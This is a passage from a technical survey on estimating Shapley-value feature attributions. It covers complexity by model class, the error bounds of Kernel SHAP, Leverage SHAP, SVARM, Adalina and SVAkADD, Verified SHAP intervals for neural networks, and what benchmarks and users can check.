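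| Model class | Distribution and rule | Exact values | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | Independent features | Polynomial | Not needed |
| The same | Empirical or hidden Markov, marginal or baseline rule | Polynomial | Not needed |
| The same | Empirical, conditional rule | #P-hard | Additive |
| A model that returns one feature | Naive Bayes, conditional rule | NP-hard | Additive |
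| Deterministic and decomposable circuits | Independent features | Polynomial | Not needed |
| Formulas in disjunctive normal form, even monotone | Independent features | #P-hard | Additive only |
| Logistic regression, probability output | Independent features | #P-hard | Additive only |
| Majority vote of trees | Fixed baseline | NP-hard | Additive only |
| Tensor trains | Tensor train, marginal rule | Polynomial, fast in parallel | Not needed |
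| Binarized networks of fixed width | Independent, empirical or tensor train, marginal rule | Polynomial | Not needed |
| Binarized networks of fixed depth | Independent features | NP-hard | Additive only |
| Additive models, numerical output | Independent features | Polynomial for splines or features with few values | Not needed in those cases |
| Additive models, yes/no output | Independent features | #P-complete, but pseudo-polynomial for features with few values | Additive only |

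## What the estimators used in practice guarantee

Software for feature attribution mostly uses estimators that reuse each evaluation for many features. For the main estimators, researchers have recently proved bounds on the additive error of all the values taken together. Most of these bounds contain a quantity that the user cannot compute, such as how far the game is from additive. Verified SHAP instead returns intervals that provably contain the exact values, but it requires the neural network's weights and does not always finish in a reasonable time.

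### Kernel SHAP as a regression

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP in the paper that gave SHAP its name, and it is probably the best-known estimator for arbitrary models. It uses the fact that the Shapley values solve a regression problem. Give each player i a number x_i, and predict the worth of a coalition by adding up its members' numbers. Among all choices that add up to v(N), the Shapley values minimize

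$$\sum_{S} w_s\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w_s=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

where s is the size of S and the sum covers every coalition except the empty one and the full group.

In the game of A, B and C, each of these six coalitions has a weight of 1/6. The Shapley values 3, 3 and 4 predict the worths of C and AB exactly, but their predictions for A, B, AC and BC are each 3 too low. The squared errors add up to 36, and no other three numbers with a total of 10 give a smaller sum.

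Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to w_s and solves the regression for those alone, because the full regression would require all 2^n worths. With 100 features, about 20% of the coalitions drawn contain either one feature or all but one. The SHAP library's version also evaluates the complement of each coalition it draws, and if the budget covers all coalitions of some size, it evaluates each of them once.

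Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly to the solution of a sampled regression, because that solution is not a plain average of independent draws. The method therefore had no guarantee for any finite number of samples for several years after 2017. In 2021, Covert and Lee analysed an unbiased variant, but only in the limit of many samples, and found that it performed worse than the original.

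### Leverage SHAP

The leverage score of an equation in a regression measures how strongly that equation can influence the fit. Sampling equations in proportion to their leverage scores is a standard way to solve a large regression approximately, but calculating the scores normally requires going through every equation, and here there are 2^n − 2. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) gives a formula for the scores that avoids going through them all.

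Since the total is fixed, only the differences between players need to be estimated. We can therefore subtract the average coefficient from each equation's coefficients, which leaves 1 − s/n for members of the coalition and −s/n for everyone else. The squares of these coefficients add up to s(n − s)/n. The weights w_s make the full regression equally sensitive to every direction in which the values can differ, so the leverage score is n·w_s times this sum, which equals 1 divided by the number of coalitions of size s. Every size therefore has the same total leverage, so Leverage SHAP can draw coalitions from the Shapley distribution, which gives every size the same probability, leaving out only the empty coalition and the full group. It also uses pairing and avoids repeats.

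Let R be the smallest possible value of the regression objective, which the exact Shapley values attain. Musco and Witter prove that on the order of

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

evaluations are enough for an objective of at most (1 + ε)R with probability 1 − δ. A further result converts this into error in the values:

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2.$$

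The unknown quantity is γ, which equals R divided by the variance of the Shapley values across players. It is small if the game is nearly additive and the players differ a lot. In the game of A, B and C, R is 6 and the Shapley values 3, 3 and 4 have variance 2/9, so γ is 27. If all the values are equal, γ is undefined. The proof also shows that the squared errors add up to at most εnR, which avoids this problem. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.18 for the three-player game, while the bound with γ is 9.2.

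Computing γ requires evaluating every coalition, so Musco and Witter could compute it only for small games. On four datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median γ ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and γ was below 1 for at least three quarters of the predictions. When they constructed games with larger γ, the errors of all the regression methods grew.

They then compared estimators on eight datasets, using boosted trees because TreeSHAP gives their exact values. With 10 evaluations per feature, the sum of squared errors, divided by the sum of the squared true values, had these averages over 100 runs:

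| Estimator | Adult | NHANES | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP without pairing | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| Kernel SHAP with pairing | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| Permutation sampling in the SHAP library | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| Leverage SHAP without pairing | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.014 |

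Leverage SHAP had on average half the error of the library's Kernel SHAP over all datasets and sample sizes where exact recovery was not possible. But most of the improvement over basic Kernel SHAP in the table comes from pairing, which reduces the error by a factor of about 5 to 10. The released code also fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of drawing it at random. Musco and Witter believe their guarantee still holds for this version but have not proved it.

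### A good fit with the wrong values

Musco and Witter explain in an appendix why they don't aim for a relative guarantee. If the algorithm can only query the worth of coalitions, the obstacle is again a single coalition that it may never query. If the game is given as a logical circuit, deciding whether any coalition has a nonzero worth is NP-complete, because it is the same problem as deciding whether any input makes the circuit output 1.

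The guarantee on the objective holds even in games with a hidden coalition, but it barely constrains the values there. Suppose that, among 20 players, one coalition of ten is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Each of the ten members has a Shapley value of 1/1,847,560, and each of the other players has a value of −1/1,847,560. An estimate of 0 for everyone has a relative error of 100%, yet its regression objective exceeds the minimum by only 1/γ of that minimum, where γ = 184,755. To rule out this estimate, ε would have to be below 1/γ, and the formula above would then require more evaluations than there are coalitions.

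Musco and Witter compare this to set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. People expect an approximation algorithm to use nearly as few sets as the optimal solution, not to choose nearly the same ones. The comparison seems less convincing for attributions, because the user wants the values themselves and the regression is only a means of finding them. The bound on the values therefore matters more, and it depends on R or γ.

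### Which coalition sizes to sample

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proves the first finite-sample bounds for Kernel SHAP. Its theorem covers any distribution over coalitions, so it also shows when Kernel SHAP has a better bound than Leverage SHAP.

From here on, the total error is the square root of the sum of all players' squared errors. Call the difference between a coalition's worth and the sum of its members' Shapley values its residual, and let r_s² be the average squared residual among coalitions of size s. For a total error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the main term in the number of evaluations is proportional to

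$$\frac{B}{\delta\varepsilon^2},\qquad B=\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}c_s\,r_s^2.$$

There is also a smaller term, n log(n/δ) for Leverage SHAP and log n times that for Kernel SHAP. The coefficients c_s depend on how often the method draws each size. Chen and colleagues also propose a compromise, the geometric mean of the two distributions. For 100 players, their definitions give:

| Method | Probability of size s proportional to | c_s for sizes 1 and 99 | c_s for size 50 |
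|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1/(s(n − s)) | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Geometric mean | 1/√(s(n − s)) | 28.6 | 5.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 1 | 100 | 4.0 |

Kernel SHAP has the better bound if an additive game fits very small and very large coalitions poorly, and Leverage SHAP has the better bound if it fits mid-sized coalitions poorly. If the residuals are the same size for all coalitions, the two bounds are equal and grow as n log n, while the bound for the geometric mean grows only as n.

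In experiments on tree models with up to 101 features, the three distributions performed similarly, with Leverage SHAP's slightly ahead. Whether the estimator solved a regression or averaged, as unbiased Kernel SHAP does, mattered more. The bound for averaging has the same form, but with the worths, corrected for coalition size, in place of the residuals. Regression therefore has an advantage when the game is close to additive. It was also generally more accurate in these tests, although slower on large images.

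Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot calculate these bounds, because the residuals of all coalitions are unknown. For Leverage SHAP, users can still limit B if the worths lie between 0 and 1. B is a multiple of the regression objective's minimum, which the Shapley values attain, so any other allocation with the same total gives an upper limit. Giving every player v(N)/n leaves no prediction error above 1, which limits B to 1,025 for 100 players. With the constants in the proof for sampling with repeats, guaranteeing a total error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence then takes about 16 million evaluations.

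### SVARM and Adalina

A Shapley value can be estimated as the average worth of coalitions with the player minus the average worth of coalitions without the player. The two averages need different weights, so SVARM, from *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, alternates between two distributions. It draws one coalition with the probability of size s proportional to 1/s and uses its worth to update the first average of every member. It then draws another with the probability of size s proportional to 1/(n − s) and updates the second average of every non-member. The stratified version described earlier also keeps separate averages for each coalition size.

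After T evaluations, 2n of which are for initialization, the variance of the basic method is at most

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\;\le\;\frac{2H_n}{T-2n}\bigl(\sigma_{i+}^2+\sigma_{i-}^2\bigr),$$

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and the unknown quantities are the variances of the worths in the two groups. If the worths lie between 0 and 1, neither variance can exceed 1/4. By Chebyshev's inequality, 100 players then need about a million evaluations for a total error of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

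Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, reduce this further for estimators that average independent draws. Each sampled worth, suitably weighted, counts in favour of the coalition's members and against everyone else. Earlier proofs bounded the error of each player and added up the failure probabilities, which costs a factor of log n. Li and colleagues bound the error of the whole list of values at once. If no worth exceeds C in absolute value, the number of evaluations is

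$$T=\frac{4nDC^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},\qquad D=\Bigl(\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(n-s)}}\Bigr)^2.$$

D is 8.1 for n = 100 players and approaches π² as n grows. The formula assumes the geometric-mean distribution, which is provably the best choice for this bound. Subtracting the same constant from every worth doesn't change the Shapley values, so worths between 0 and 1 can be shifted to lie between −1/2 and 1/2. With C = 1/2, the example takes 300,000 evaluations.

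Adalina itself uses the average of the sampled worths as the constant it subtracts. If a model's predictions stay between 0.8 and 0.9 whichever features are known, subtracting 0.85 reduces the average squared worth from about 0.72 to at most 0.0025, and the expected squared error falls accordingly. However, the proven bound for this adaptive version has larger constants and requires 3.2 million evaluations in the example. In the tests of Li and colleagues, unbiased Kernel SHAP was sometimes much more accurate than Adalina for Shapley values. Unbiased Kernel SHAP subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size, which suits games whose worth increases with size.

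For this kind of estimator, pairing a coalition with its complement amounts to estimating the average of the game and its dual, so whatever the two worths have in common cancels out. This always helps if the worths never change sign, but it can increase the error if complements tend to have worths of opposite sign. In an additive game, for example, v(S) and v(N) already determine the worth of the complement, so evaluating it adds no information.

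The table compares the bounds for a total error of ε. The last column again assumes 100 players, worths between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence. The bound for permutation sampling comes from applying the inequality of Li and colleagues to whole orders.

| Estimator | Evaluations, up to constants | Unknown quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | B/(δε²) | Residuals of the additive fit | 16 million |
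| SVARM | n log n · σ²/(δε²) | Variance σ² of the worths | 1.0 million |
| Averaging with the geometric-mean distribution | nC² log(1/δ)/ε² | Largest worth C | 0.3 million |
| Adalina | nC² log(1/δ)/ε² | Largest worth C | 3.2 million |
| Permutation sampling | nV log(1/δ)/ε² | Average sum V of squared contributions in an order | 15 million, or 0.15 million if monotone |

These are proven upper limits and do not rank the methods by accuracy, as Leverage SHAP's good results in experiments show. The last row shows the effect of monotonicity. In a monotone game, the contributions in an order are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so V is at most 1. Without monotonicity, the worth can change between 0 and 1 at every step, and V can be 100. Averaging methods therefore have an advantage in games for single predictions, which are rarely monotone.

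A total error of 0.1 still allows one player's value to be wrong by 0.1. Reducing the total error to 0.01 would limit every player's error to 0.01, but it would take 100 times as many evaluations, or 30 million for the averaging method. For monotone games, Hoeffding's inequality gave the same guarantee for permutation sampling with 4.1 million evaluations.

### Fitting a richer game

Kernel SHAP fits an additive game to the sampled worths. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier, 2026) proposes SVAkADD, which instead fits a k-additive game, one that allows interactions among at most k players. The game of A, B and C is 2-additive, because its only interaction is the overlap between A and B. SVAkADD fits the k-additive game by weighted least squares and obtains its Shapley values directly from the fitted coefficients.

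The computed Shapley values are exact for the fitted game, called the surrogate. By additivity, their errors for the original game equal the Shapley values of the difference between the two games. If the surrogate gives every coalition's worth to within α, every Shapley value is correct to within 2α. But α must bound the error over all coalitions, and a sample measures the error for only some of them.

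Pelegrina and colleagues prove that for k = 1, 2 and 3, fitting the surrogate to all coalitions with Kernel SHAP's weights gives the exact Shapley values of the original game, even if the surrogate fits individual worths badly. They prove nothing about fits to a sample. (They state that no guarantee exists for any least-squares estimator, but Leverage SHAP already had one for k = 1.)

A larger k makes the surrogate more flexible but also requires more data. With k = 3, the surrogate has n(n² + 5)/6 coefficients and needs at least about that many evaluations, which is 129 for 9 players (a quarter of all coalitions), 469 for 14, and 166,750 for 100. In tests on games with 9 to 14 players, k = 3 was the best compromise. With this setting, SVAkADD approached the exact values faster than Kernel SHAP on four datasets and more slowly on two. With very few evaluations, SVAkADD was less accurate than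 some of the other methods. The paper concludes that no method is best in all cases.

Sampling can also correct the surrogate's error. Li and colleagues describe this regression-adjusted approach, which Witter and colleagues proposed in 2025. It fits a surrogate whose Shapley values are easy to compute, uses random coalitions to estimate the Shapley values of the remainder (the original function minus the surrogate), and adds the two. If fitting and estimation use separate samples, a poor surrogate makes the result noisier but does not bias it. The bounds for averaging then apply to the remainder, which is small when the surrogate is good.

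### Proven intervals for neural networks

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods for proving properties of neural networks, such as that no small change to an input can alter the output. Its algorithm sorts coalitions into branches. In each branch, some features are present, some are absent and the rest are undecided. The algorithm calculates a lower and an upper limit on the explained feature's marginal contribution within each branch, and multiplies both by the branch's total Shapley weight. It then adds up the lower limits and the upper limits separately over all branches, which gives an interval that must contain the exact Shapley value. To narrow the interval, it splits a branch in two by deciding one more feature.

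In the game of A, B and C, player A contributes between 0 and 6, so the first interval for its value is 0 to 6. Splitting on B gives two branches, each with a weight of 1/2. A always contributes 6 if B is absent and 0 if B is present, so the lower and upper limits now agree, and the value is exactly 3. The algorithm never has to split on C. In general, if r of the s decided features are present, the branch has a weight of

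$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}},$$

so there is no need to list its coalitions.

The limits come from passing ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a and b are both between 0 and 1, then 2a − 3b + 1 is between −2 and 3, so a neuron that computes this and replaces negative values with 0 outputs a value between 0 and 3. Boetius and colleagues use a more precise version that tracks linear functions and is exact for linear models. Many networks are linear within regions of their input space, so a branch often needs no further splitting once it lies in one of these regions. The number of branches is still exponential in the worst case.

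They calculated attributions for networks trained on tabular data, using 100 background records and a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. The table gives median times for some of the datasets. The 10% and 1% columns give the time until every interval extended at most that percentage of the network's output on either side of its midpoint. A dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

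| Dataset | Features | Listing all coalitions | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

The running time depends on more than the number of features. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, the algorithm found no tight intervals. On the Mushroom dataset, it took 25 seconds for a piecewise-linear network but 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh activations. An interval of 10% on either side is also wide when there are many features. With 60 features, the average attribution is under 2% of the total, so such an interval often doesn't show whether a feature's attribution is positive or negative.

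The largest exact result is for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Boetius and colleagues divided the image into 64 patches, which gives about 10^19 coalitions, and computed all the exact values in 34 seconds. They attribute the speed to many coalitions having the same worth. A likely reason is that much of such an image is black, and replacing a black patch with a baseline of zero changes nothing. Images without large uniform areas may therefore be much harder.

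### What benchmarks with known values show

Measuring an estimator's error requires the exact values, so researchers test on games where these are available. Most use tree models or games with few players, and both choices leave out difficult cases. The trees in Musco and Witter's tests have a maximum depth of four, so each path tests at most four features. With a fixed baseline, the game therefore has no interactions among more than four features. Such a model cannot produce a game in which one hidden coalition of 50 features matters only as a whole. Low errors on these models are good evidence about similar models, but they don't show how an estimator performs when many features interact.

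Verified SHAP makes it possible to test estimators on neural networks with more features than before. On these networks, as on tree models, Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP. However, the accuracy of TreeMSR, a regression-adjusted estimator that uses trees as surrogates, varied widely between datasets, which Boetius and colleagues say was not apparent from its tests on tree models. The tests include only networks for which Verified SHAP could finish, so they favour easier cases.

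Individual features can also have large relative errors even when the average error is low. Leverage SHAP's average error of 0.014 on the Communities dataset is a ratio of squares, so the Euclidean norm of the error is about 12% of the norm of the Shapley values. If the squared error is spread evenly over about 100 features, each feature's error is about 1.2% of the norm of the values. The typical error is then larger than the value of a feature that is 1% of that norm.

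### What a user can check

For most of these methods, checking that the attributions add up to v(N) says little about their accuracy. Kernel SHAP, Leverage SHAP and SVAkADD impose the correct total, and in permutation sampling and Adalina it follows from the formulas. Even random numbers would pass the check if they were adjusted to have the correct total. SVARM's estimates need not add up to v(N), so a discrepancy reveals an error, but errors of opposite sign can cancel and go undetected.

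Repeating the estimation with new random samples is more informative. If a feature's value changes sign between runs, its sign is not reliable. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the values are right. In a game with one hidden coalition, practically every run returns the same wrong answer. Runs that use the same background data also share any error in the worths. Many repetitions can also take longer than an exact calculation. On the Mushroom dataset, 100 runs of Kernel SHAP with the largest sample that fitted in memory took 346 seconds, while Verified SHAP computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

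Confidence intervals are easy to calculate for methods that average independent draws, but they usually rely on the normal approximation, which fails if rare coalitions matter. Intervals with a proven confidence level are very wide at ordinary budgets. With 100 features, worths between 0 and 1, and 10 evaluations per feature, the formula of Li and colleagues guarantees a total error of at most 1.7. For comparison, if the 100 values were equal and added up to 1, the square root of their sum of squares would be 0.1.

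For a regression or a surrogate, one can also compare the worths of some new coalitions with the fitted predictions. Large discrepancies show that the game is far from the fitted form, so the bounds are weak. Small discrepancies suggest that the fit is good for typical coalitions, but they cannot rule out a rare coalition with a large effect. If the model is a neural network and its weights are available, it may be worth starting Verified SHAP, since its intervals are valid whenever one stops it. The first few intervals usually show whether they will become narrow enough to be useful.
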